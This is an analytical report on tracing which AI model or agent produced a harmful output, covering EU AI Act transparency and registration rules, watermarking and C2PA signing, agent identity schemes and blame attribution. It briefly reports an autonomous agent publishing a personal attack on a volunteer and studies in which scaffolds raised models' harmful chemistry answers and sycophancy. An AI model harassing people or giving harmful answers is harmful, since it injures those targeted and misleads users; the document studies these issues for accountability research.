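The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the main guide to the article's meaning, though they are not binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, before formally adopting them. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission would adopt the guidelines once all the translations were ready, and they would apply only from then. By 5 November, the Commission's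 web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 22 translations and described the guidelines as adopted, but gave no separate adoption date.

Article 50(1) requires the software firm to design its chatbot to tell the patient that it is an AI system. One notice at the start is usually enough, but the guidelines call for periodic reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as when they seek health advice. Notices that only describe the technology, such as "this system uses LLMs", do not meet the guidelines. The firm can comply with a banner that gives no information about where the answers come from.

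The guidelines set a stricter rule for agents, which must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The volunteer attacked by the OpenClaw agent could not find out whom it was acting for. This is the strongest naming rule in the guidelines and probably the most open to legal challenge, because Article 50(1) mentions only disclosing that a person is dealing with an AI system. A company fined for concealing the person behind its agent could reasonably argue that the Commission had added a duty the Act does not contain. The duty also falls on the provider that designs the agent, so an operator who rewrites the agent's instructions might still stay hidden.

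Some services mix people and machines. The guidelines require disclosure of the AI-generated replies unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them as the main party to the conversation. The gig workers on the dating apps, who only tapped a suggested reply, would be a hard case. (Those apps targeted Americans, so the Act would not have covered them anyway.)

Under the marking duty in Article 50(2), providers can use watermarks, metadata, cryptographic signatures or other methods, and may rely on a mark that an upstream model supplier has already applied. They do not have to keep a full history of where the content came from and how it changed. The European Commission says the duty focuses on how the content came about, "not on who created the content". That passage is mainly about protecting the personal data of people who use AI, so it should not stop a company from naming itself or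 its model.

Article 50(3) adds little, because a shop that reads its customers' emotions from their faces must tell them so but need not say whose software it uses.

Under Article 50(4), deployers must visibly label deep fakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has checked its substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, the responsible party's identity and contact details should then be easy to find. Oddly, this exception does more for accountability than the labelling rule, because it helps readers find out whom to complain to, while a label only shows that AI wrote the text. In practice, though, most news sites name their publisher either way.

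Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with an annual turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

### What the Code of Practice asks providers to name

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, sets out how providers and deployers can meet the marking and labelling duties. Signing is voluntary, but Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance.

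Under the Code, signatories "will" do what the Act requires, are "encouraged" to do certain other things, and "may" do others. For images, audio, video and text in a file format that can carry metadata, they will generally apply at least two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata recording whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and a hidden watermark.

The Code encourages signatories to include the AI system's name, the provider's company name and the time of generation in the metadata, but it does not require any names. Signatories may also include the underlying model's identifier and version number, which the Code gives the lowest priority even though an engineer would need them most.

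According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the first draft of the Code tried to impose firm obligations on model providers that signed it, whereas the final Code only encourages them to mark outputs at the model level. The firm also reports that an earlier version included a measure for adding provenance information and a signature of the generating system to the metadata.

By the second draft, this information was optional. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, objected that the drafters were sacrificing transparency about systems to protect people's privacy. It wanted to make information about tools, models, operations and their sequence mandatory, and to treat data that could identify a person separately. This distinction seems right, since one normally can't learn anything about a person from the version number of the model they used.

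But the drafters had less freedom than this criticism implies. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains that the Code imposes no obligations beyond those in the Act, and Article 50 contains no general duty to name the source. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Bontcheva and colleagues tell signatories to keep business-sensitive information out of the richer metadata, so a software firm that regards its choice of model as a trade secret has a reason to leave it out.

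### Interoperable detectors by February 2027

A mark that contains no name can still be traced to a provider, because each signatory must offer a way to check whether its own system made the content. If Google's detector recognises the watermark in an image, a Google system probably made it. But the person checking has to know which detector to use. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, points out that fact-checkers and researchers have to upload an image to each provider's tool in turn.

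Signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists four ways of doing this:

- a publicly available, industry-standard interface that passes each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector that a consortium of signatories operates
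- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability

These options could reveal quite different amounts about the source. A signpost points to a particular detector and so, in most cases, to the company behind the watermark. A shared detector might return only "AI-generated" for any output from the consortium, which would serve the Act's purpose but not identify the provider. The Code requires detection results to include any additional information in the mark, but they still won't name the provider if it left its name out.

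Suppose the clinic's three suppliers each watermark the text their models produce. Running all three detectors on the saved answer might show that supplier B's model wrote it, even though B's name appears nowhere. If the software firm instead adds one watermark of its own to every answer, detection leads only to the firm. The Code permits either arrangement. (How reliably anyone can detect a watermark in text, or forge one, is a technical question of its own.)

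The patient might not be able to run the test. Watermarks in plain text are less reliable, so signatories may restrict the detectors for them to verified experts with a legitimate need. The examples include regulators, police, journalists, researchers and civil society organisations, but not injured people or their lawyers. The patient would probably have to persuade one of these experts to help.

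Two other provisions would help in a lawsuit. Anyone who runs a test can download a signed result that includes the time and a hash of the content (a short code computed from it), which makes it harder for the other side to dispute what the detector found. A signatory that stops providing its own detector without a replacement, for instance because it closes, must give the detector to the market surveillance authorities. A bankrupt firm's marks could then remain readable even if its router log had disappeared.

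### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires the fullest record. It became law in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start to 2 August 2026. The Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, these companies must give images, video and audio a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The disclosure can contain this information or link to a permanent website that has it.

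Even this record may not identify the model, because the law requires the system's name and version. An image app that routes requests among three models could truthfully give its own version number without saying which model made the picture. The disclosure duty also excludes text, so it would not cover the clinic's chatbot even if the software firm had a million users. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

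China's labelling measures and an accompanying mandatory technical standard have been in force since 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services must add visible labels in many situations. They must also put a hidden label in a file's metadata, with the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Services do not have to state the model or its version. If Moonshot had labelled a document that Claude allegedly wrote for a Kimi user, the label could have named Moonshot's service without naming Claude and still met the rules on identifying the source.

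Chinese platforms have to check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find one. If there is no label but the user says the content is AI-generated, or the platform detects signs that it is, the platform marks it as possible or suspected AI content. The platform also adds its own name or code to the metadata, so the file can show who distributed the content as well as who generated it.

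India's amended rules for online intermediaries, which took effect on 20 February 2026, cover realistic audio and visual material and mostly exclude text. A service that lets people create such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar record with a unique identifier. The record must identify the intermediary's "computer resource" that created or altered the material, meaning the tool or service and not necessarily the model inside it. An intermediary that breaks the rules risks losing its legal protection against liability for what users post.

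| Rule | Outputs covered | Provider named | System or tool named | Version named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Text, images, audio, video | No | No | No |
| EU, Code of Practice | The same | Encouraged | Encouraged | Optional, for the model |
| California | Images, audio, video | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the system |
| China | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Yes, by name or code | No | No |
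| India | Realistic images, audio, video | Indirectly, through its tool | Yes | No |

The identifiers that these three jurisdictions require may be more useful than a version number. A company could use one to look up the model, the prompt and the account behind an output without publishing any of them, but only if it keeps good logs. The EU Code does not include such an identifier in its list of encouraged information.

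### How C2PA metadata works

Signed metadata usually relies on technology from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the BBC. IPTC considers this the only technology that meets the Code's description, but IPTC has a stake in it because it runs a C2PA scheme for news publishers.

Suppose the clinic's chatbot generates a picture showing the patient how to use an inhaler. The firm's software writes statements about the picture, called assertions, which record that an AI model created it and which program the firm used, and can also name the model. The software then computes a hash of the picture, a value that would change if anybody altered the picture. It lists the assertions and the hash in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate from an outside authority links that key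 to the firm's name. The software stores the whole package, called a manifest, in the image file.

To check the picture, a verifier's software recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. If all three checks succeed, the verifier knows that the firm signed the manifest and that nobody has changed the picture since. The verifier can also read what the firm asserted, but cannot tell from the manifest whether it is true.

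If someone then crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds its own signed manifest and keeps the earlier one. Model suppliers could use the same method. Supplier B could sign the picture when its model generates it, and the firm could add a second manifest before showing the picture to the patient. The picture would then carry a record of both companies.

The Code only encourages providers to identify themselves in the signed metadata, but providers that follow it will often do so anyway, because a certificate names the signer. If a provider hires another company to do the marking, that company's name may appear on the certificate instead.

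A screenshot is a new file that shows the picture but contains none of the manifest. Uploading a picture often removes the manifest too, because platforms compress images and discard their metadata. To preserve the record, the platform would have to sign a new manifest that recorded the compression, because compression changes the data and the old hash no longer matches. C2PA also allows a watermark in the picture to point to a copy of the manifest stored online. This can restore the record after a screenshot if the watermark survives and somebody still maintains the online store.

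### How often platforms keep or show the record

OpenAI warns on its help pages that most social media platforms remove metadata from uploaded images. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a test video made with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA metadata, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and only in the description, where many people would miss it.

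In a larger test the same month, the publication *Indicator* posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. This figure measures visible labels, not how often the original metadata survived. A platform can read the metadata, add an "AI" label and then discard the provider's name, which would count as a success in this test even though anyone tracing the source needs that name.

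Many outputs may have had no metadata to preserve. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them.

These figures predate the EU's marking duty and California's law, and the share of generators that mark their images has probably risen since. There is less reason to expect platforms in the EU to improve, because the European Commission does not treat a platform that merely distributes other people's content as a deployer and only encourages it to preserve marks. The Code does require signatories to try to retain metadata when their own AI systems transform a file, and to prohibit users from deliberately removing it. If somebody removes the mark anyway and spreads a deep fake, Slaughter and May expects difficult questions about who is liable under the Act and in what proportion.

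From January 2027, California's AB 853 requires large platforms to detect provenance data that follows recognised standards and let users inspect it, and bars them from knowingly removing it. This better addresses the problem the two tests found, because even a perfect record made at generation is of little use if the next company to handle the output deletes it.

### Text, private answers and agents' actions

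Signed metadata does not help with the clinic's written advice, because plain text has nowhere to store it. Under the Code, a watermark alone is enough for such text, and signatories have to watermark free-form text only when it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Short advice such as "Take two tablets every four hours" would not need a mark, even though it could do serious harm.

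A longer answer to the patient would fall under the marking duty even though only the patient was meant to read it. The duty to label published text visibly would not apply, as in the European Commission's example of a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. The patient would get a notice that the chatbot is an AI system and perhaps a watermark that only experts can read, but neither the notice nor the watermark would have to name a company.

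Agents create a different gap because many of their actions produce no content to mark. The guidelines exclude web requests and browser actions that people are not meant to perceive, as well as messages that only other machines will process. If an agent books the wrong flight, the airline's ordinary software may send a confirmation email that does not show that an AI system placed the order.

Source code is also exempt, including comments integral to it. If the OpenClaw agent had been subject to these rules, the personal attack it published on its blog would have needed a mark, but its proposed change to matplotlib would not. The exemption spares programmers from having to keep hidden signals in their files, but a company investigating faulty AI-written code cannot expect to learn from the code which model wrote it.

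### Open-weight models

Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but not to a model published as a component for others to build on. The European Commission encourages developers of such models to add marking where this is proportionate and feasible. The company that turns the model into a product must make sure the product's outputs are marked.

People who run a model themselves can avoid attaching a record of the source to its outputs. The original release of the image generator Stable Diffusion added a watermark after the model had generated the image, and anyone running the software could delete the line of code that added it. Training the model to produce watermarked images makes the watermark harder to remove, but users can still retrain the model to stop producing it.

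Signing is even less suitable for a model on somebody's own computer. A signature is convincing only if the key stays secret, and software that signs on a user's machine needs access to a key there. Bontcheva and colleagues accept this and relax the rules on protecting keys for local use. This is sensible, but a signature made with a key that users can extract proves very little about who made the file.

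California tries to control distribution instead. A provider covered by the law must contractually require anyone who licenses its system to keep the disclosure function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. This works for a commercial customer with an account, but revocation would probably achieve little against thousands of anonymous people who already have the files. From 2027, websites that host generative AI systems for download must also stop knowingly offering ones that do not add the disclosures, which should at least make those systems harder to find.

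### Signed records that name the wrong model

A signature can be valid even when the statement it signs is false. If Moonshot had signed the answers it allegedly obtained from Claude as the work of Kimi, a verifier would have found a valid certificate and a matching hash, but the record would have named the wrong model. Nikon had a similar problem with its cameras. In September 2025 it revoked its C2PA certificates after a photographer showed that one of them could be made to sign an image it had not taken.

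The signature would still have some value because it would tie Moonshot to the claim. A customer who later learned the truth, perhaps through a regulator, could help prove concealment by producing a dated statement that the company could not easily disown. Lying in a signed record is riskier than saying nothing, which may be one reason companies prefer to keep the model's name optional.

An honest signer can be wrong too. A software firm that ordered GPT-5 from a reseller and received GLM-4-9B would sign "GPT-5", and its signature would show only what the firm believed. The record would be much stronger if the company that ran the model signed the output first and everyone further down the chain had to pass that signature on, which none of the four jurisdictions requires. A reseller that was substituting models could not produce OpenAI's signature for a GLM answer, so the firm would notice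 that the signature was missing before the answer reached a patient.

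## The view that models and agents should be registered and identifiable

If the clinic's chatbot sent a short plain-text answer, or the patient kept only a screenshot, there may be no signature or watermark to check. Supporters of registration would therefore keep the identifying information in a register, separate from the output. Similarly, police can trace a car from its number plate because an authority keeps a register of owners' names.

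For AI, this takes a register that lists models or systems with the company responsible for each, and a log that links a particular answer to an entry in the register. With only the register, the patient would learn that the software firm uses models A, B and C, which the firm's contracts already show. If there were no register, the log might contain only an internal label such as "med-fast-2", which would mean little to outsiders once the firm had closed.

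### What a register entry needs to contain

Suppose the patient received the bad advice on 9 March 2027, and the router log gives the identifier B-417 for that answer. A useful entry might look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | B-417 | Match the log to the entry, even if the supplier has renamed the model |
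| Version | 4.2, with a hash of the model's parameters | Test the model that answered and not its successor |
| Responsible legal entity | Supplier B GmbH, Munich | Know whom to question or sue |
| Base model | Open-weight model Q, version 3 | Look for the same fault in other products built on Q |
| Dates of service | 1 February to 20 March 2027 | Confirm that the model was in use that day |

The dates can help even without a log. If the register showed that C's model came into service only in April, that model could not have produced an answer in March, and the patient would have two possible sources left instead of three.

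Companies are most likely to object to the base-model field, since some treat their choice of supplier as a trade secret. A register could show that field only to regulators, who could still connect complaints about different products, but the patient would have to ask them for the model's name.

### The EU database

The EU has created a public register for AI systems, though not for the models inside them. Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems before putting them on the market. The requirement covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system. Private deployers need not, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a private clinic using one would not appear in the register.

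Under Article 71, most of the database must be public and machine-readable. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the entries for police, migration and border control systems. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

Annex VIII requires the provider's contact details, the system's trade name, any other "unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable, its purpose, and whether it is still on the market. It has no field for the base model, the version or the dates of service, though a provider could volunteer some of this when describing the system's components. Providers must keep entries up to date, but the annex does not require them to preserve earlier ones, so an entry that is accurate today may not help with an injury that happened last March.

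The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced the information required in one part of the register. A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk, even though it falls within an Annex III category, must register it as an exception. The Commission had proposed abolishing that duty. The final law kept it, but providers no longer have to submit a summary of their reasons or a list of the countries where the system is on sale. Outsiders can see which exception a provider relied on, but not why it thought the exception applied.

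The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

Article 49 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed rules, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, and registering a system means declaring that it meets requirements that are not yet in force. It would therefore be hard to penalise a company for not registering before December 2027. The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* still has "POC" on its front page, presumably for "proof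 of concept".

The clinic's chatbot might never appear in this database. It would probably belong there if it triaged emergency patients, because Annex III lists that use. If the firm sold it for diagnosis or treatment, it would more likely be a medical device, which Article 49 does not cover. Medical devices have their own EU database, Eudamed. Its numbering system is better suited to tracing software, because a significant change, such as a modified algorithm, requires a new device identifier, while a bug fix changes only a second number that works like a version number. But these numbers identify the firm's product, not the supplier's model.

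### China's filing system

China comes closer to registering models. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. An app that calls another provider's filed model needs only a lighter registration with the regulator's local office. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered apps.

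In April 2024, China's regulator announced that apps already online must display the name and filing number of the model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. China's labelling rules do not require a generated file to include the model's name, so users may learn more from the app's page than from the output.

A patient using a Chinese equivalent of the clinic's chatbot could therefore write down a model's name without help. But if the app used three models, it could list all three without showing which one had answered. The rule also doesn't require a version number. If Anthropic's account of Moonshot is right, a Kimi user who looked up the filing would have found Moonshot's model listed, even though Claude was writing the answers.

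### What the AI Act would give an investigator

Other duties in the AI Act could help identify the model in the clinic case. Under Article 53, companies that supply general-purpose models must give documentation to firms that build products on them. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the release date, the architecture and the licence. The annex does not list the model's name, but a supplier could hardly describe a model without naming it.

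This duty applies whether or not the product is high-risk, but suppliers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The duty began on 2 August 2025, although suppliers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. An investigator with access to the software firm's files should therefore be able to list the models that could have answered the patient, but the documentation does not record which one did.

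For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider and each supplier, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to this rule by name and made breaches punishable by fines. A firm could use the agreement to require a supplier to help trace an answer, but the Act does not specify such a term. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, warns that real supply chains are often much more complex than the roles in the Act suggest. A firm that buys from a reseller, for instance, may have no agreement with the company running the model.

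The most useful duties concern logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. It does not explicitly require the log to name the model. A regulator could reasonably argue that the log must do so, because investigating a risky answer from a three-model router requires knowing which model produced it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, lists model versions among the things that current logs typically record, so many firms may already log this information.

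Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months if they control them. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty, but the router log is on the firm's computers, so the clinic may have nothing to keep. Six months is also short compared with the three years a patient has to start a product liability claim. The period has to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator might expect longer for medical advice, although data protection law favors shorter retention.

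| Duty | What it could provide in the clinic case | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, Art. 53 | The firm's list of possible models | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models |
| Registration, Arts. 49 and 71 | The product's name and provider, for Annex III uses | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice |
| Supplier agreement, Art. 25(4) | Help from the supplier, if the contract provides for it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
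| Provider's logs, Arts. 12 and 19 | Probably the model that answered | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer's logs, Art. 26 | Whatever log data the clinic controls | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The high-risk rules may not apply to this chatbot even on those dates, because the firm in the earlier example put it on the market in January 2027. The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. The law firm COBALT notes that the regulation does not clarify what counts as such a change. Replacing one of the three models arguably would count, but it is less clear whether a supplier's unannounced update to one of them would. If the system was intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

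If the chatbot is a medical device, the Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 25 where medical device law offers equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to decide. If the chatbot is neither a medical device nor an Annex III system, the log duties will not apply to it.

In March 2027 the AI Act would not require anyone to be able to identify which model advised the patient, so a missing log would be only weak evidence against the firm.

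The Omnibus does let the EU's AI Office order a company to retain all the data needed for an inquiry. But the Office mainly supervises very large online platforms and search engines, along with products whose model and system come from the same corporate group, where the model's supplier is already known. National authorities will supervise most products like the clinic's, which combine several companies' work.

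### Identifiers for agents

A register of companies' products would not have revealed who was running the OpenClaw agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) would address this problem by giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session with Claude 3, an identifier that people dealing with it could use to look up linked information. The paper compares this to aviation, where one identifier picks out a particular Boeing 747 and other records describe the whole type.

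With such an identifier, an investigator could trace the responsible company, and a bystander could find out whom to contact to shut the system down. Chan and colleagues think the case for identifiers is strongest where a system can have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people. They also discuss how those who would benefit from identifiers could encourage adoption. A site like GitHub could refuse accounts to agents without one, which would probably achieve more than asking anonymous operators to register voluntarily.

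Standards bodies have started on parts of this. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre proposed a project to examine how far existing login and permission standards can be adapted for agent identity and authorisation. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, argued in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that an agent should act under visibly delegated authority instead of logging in as its user. Otherwise a bank's records cannot show whether the customer or the customer's software acted. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is working on signatures for automated web requests, so that a website can verify which operator sent them.

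This work is mostly about whether an agent has permission to do something and who gave that permission. It could have identified the operator of the OpenClaw agent, but an operator's name does not reveal the model, which the operator can change at any time.

### China's split-knowledge design

Most identity schemes for agents show the operator's name to a platform, a trading partner or the public. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national system that tries to avoid this. Several of them work for the state bodies that helped build it. They wrote before its launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, and report no results from real use.

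A person first proves their identity through a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. They then link each agent to a pseudonym held by the State Information Center, another government body that does not know who they are. The ministry does not know which agent they have linked. Businesses that deal with the agent see neither the person's name nor the link.

If the agent publishes a libel on a website that required a signed credential for that action, the website's records identify the agent. An authority can then use legal process to compel the Center to disclose the pseudonym and the ministry to disclose the person behind it. He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. Websites can also accept requests without a credential, and those requests can't be traced this way.

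They argue that monitoring, reputation and preventive controls are all useful, but that a victim has a remedy only if the action can be reliably traced to a specific legal person. They also accept that this person may be a front for someone else. The argument is persuasive for the OpenClaw case but too strong as a general claim, since the clinic's patient can sue the software firm without tracing anything.

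The scheme is weak because only institutional rules keep the two halves apart. A state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone, and no cryptographic safeguard would block an improper request. He and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that involving two agencies at least leaves a procedural record, but that record helps only if someone independent can inspect it.

### Assigning blame from a signed record

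When several agents acted together, knowing who ran each one does not settle who caused the harm. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a method for working this out, mainly for factories and warehouses where AI models direct robots. Every participant signs each message it sends and cites the earlier messages that prompted it. The system seals the messages in batches so anyone can detect later deletions or forgeries.

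After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose intended effects never contributed to the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages that would have prevented the accident had they been different, while holding certain other events fixed where necessary. Each message in that set receives a grade:

ρ = 1 ÷ (number of messages changed + number of events held fixed)

A participant's grade is the highest that any of its messages receives. If changing one command alone would have prevented the accident, its sender gets 1. If two senders each gave a command that was enough to cause the accident, both commands would have had to change to prevent it, so each sender gets ½. Audita then re-runs the events without the suspected cause to check the result. It reports separately whether the participant broke a duty, because someone can cause harm without doing anything wrong.

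In the clinic case, the firm's instructions and model B's answer might each have been necessary for the injury. Both would then get a grade of 1, while models A and C, which sent nothing, would get 0. The grades need not add up to 1, so a court could not use them to divide €60,000. But it could use them to clear the suppliers of A and C, which it cannot do with the risk-weighted shares discussed earlier.

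Du and Chen compared Audita with language models that read a log and identify who was responsible. On an earlier benchmark, the best such method had identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. In tests with groups of models solving school mathematics problems, Audita cut the error in assigning responsibility to about a third. Du and Chen also built a benchmark of physical incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents. Audita exactly recovered the responsibility they had assigned in these incidents, and forged records did not change its results. It assigned no blame when nobody was at fault, whereas the language models always did.

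These are good results, but Du and Chen designed the benchmark themselves, and the guarantees depend on conditions that the clinic would struggle to meet. All influence between participants has to pass through the record, signing keys have to stay secure, and exact checking requires rerunning the same model under the same settings. For a commercial model on a supplier's servers, the check is statistical rather than exact. As with signed metadata, a valid signature does not prove that the named model wrote the answer.

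Audita's handling of deleted evidence would be useful well beyond factories. If someone deletes evidence, the system flags the gap and reports a wider range of possible responsibility, so the deletion cannot clear anyone of responsibility. Courts could apply the same principle to missing router logs without adopting the rest of the system.

### Unregistered copies, false entries and frequent updates

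A law can require businesses that sell products to register whatever models they use, and these businesses presumably cause most of the harm to customers. Cloud hosts and app stores could also ask for a registration number. No register will list every copy of an open-weight model, because private copies would be left out and people planning fraud are the least likely to sign up.

Modified models are harder to cover. Many firms fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this does not always make them the provider of a new model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act does not say who must keep the documentation current in that case. A register could require a short entry naming the base model and whoever modified it, without imposing all the duties of a model provider.

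False entries are harder to prevent, because a registrar mostly records what companies tell it. The EU database requires providers to prove who they are, but that does not prove which model they use. An inspector can still compare an entry with the supplier's invoices. If a firm has registered model B but never paid supplier B, the entry is suspect. Someone has to carry out these checks, however, and they would miss a reseller that pays for some genuine access and substitutes a cheaper model the rest of the time.

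Some models change every few weeks, and requiring a company to complete a new form each time would be unreasonable. A compromise could follow the medical device system, with a new registration for significant changes and an automatic version number for small ones. A supplier's software can compute a hash of the parameters whenever it loads a model and write it to the log. A firm using the model may change its own instructions even more often, so it would need to save those too. The firm cannot rely on the model name to identify the version if a supplier changes the model without changing the name it returns, so suppliers would have to report the version with every answer.

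### Cost and surveillance

Small firms can fairly complain about paperwork, but they have much less reason to complain about logging which model produced each answer. A line with the time, a request number and the model's version takes perhaps 200 bytes, so a million answers would need about 200 megabytes. The earlier worry about cost was about storing years of medical conversations, which the firm doesn't need to identify the model if the patient or clinic has kept a transcript with a matching time or request number.

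The larger expense is probably organisational. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that the policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A firm could pay to store logs for years and still fail to find the patient's answer.

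Surveillance is a serious objection to registering agents, because a list of everyone's agents could reveal what people buy, read and say. Even in the Chinese design, a website can link all of one agent's credentialed actions over time, though it doesn't know whose agent it is. The objection is much weaker for companies' models, because a list of the models behind commercial chatbots reveals little about any private person.

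He and colleagues suggest choosing an identity system according to whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. They think it can make sense for the state to hold the identities if companies are the main threat. Where people distrust the state, they could hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal, or several independent parties could each hold part of a cryptographic key. He and colleagues make the rule of law a condition for using any such system, but they leave open whether China meets it. A country could also limit the risk by requiring identifiers only for consequential actions, such as payments, as Chan and colleagues suggest. An agent reading the news would then not need one.

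## The view that naming the model adds little or does harm

Sceptics doubt that naming the model in a log entry or register would help the patient much. They argue that the name explains little about a harmful answer, that publishing it has drawbacks, and that most people would ignore it. Few of them write about model names specifically, so their case draws on other debates about safety testing, secrecy, free speech and warning labels.

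### How much the name explains

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without knowing the setting in which it runs. A phishing email, for instance, is an ordinary email that links to a malicious web page, which the model never sees. An investigator would therefore learn very little about the fraud from knowing which model wrote the email.

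Their essay is mainly about misuse, though, and they exclude a case much like the clinic's from their argument. They think it makes sense to study the models when people rely too heavily on flawed ones for legal or medical advice. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, depending on the problem.

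Researchers have since tested this by keeping a model fixed and changing its harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it instructions, information and tools. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open-weight models in five harnesses on 156 cases from a simulated bank, whose rules paraphrased EU law. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, ranked first of the four when a second copy of it reviewed each action, handling 93.6% of cases correctly. It ranked last, with 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's rules.

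Another model's score hardly changed between harnesses. Across the experiment, changing the harness moved a model's score by 1.9 to 11.5 percentage points, while models in the same harness differed by 3.9 to 7.7 points. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently fell just short of statistical significance.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found much larger effects when they sent harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and in five scientific harnesses. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any try produced a harmful answer. The DrugAgent harness raised GPT-5.2's failure rate from 2% to 72%, while the STELLA harness left it unchanged. An investigator who knew only that the model was GPT-5.2 could not tell which of these systems was involved. Knowing only the harness would not be enough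 either, because DrugAgent raised the failure rate by 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and not at all for GPT-6-Luna.

Studies that try to separate the model's influence from the scaffold's differ on how large each is. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 answers from six models and found that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. Without a scaffold, the five models that took all four tests ranged from 67.0% to 85.2% safe. But the 0.5% figure hides large opposite effects on individual models. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, a scaffold that split questions into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

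*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) attributes 81% of the variation in coding ability between agents to the model, using runs in which several models and scaffolds overlapped. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 54% to 93%, and coding ability is not the same as safety. By contrast, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that stable differences between models were smaller than the combined variation from scaffolds, benchmarks and individual tasks.

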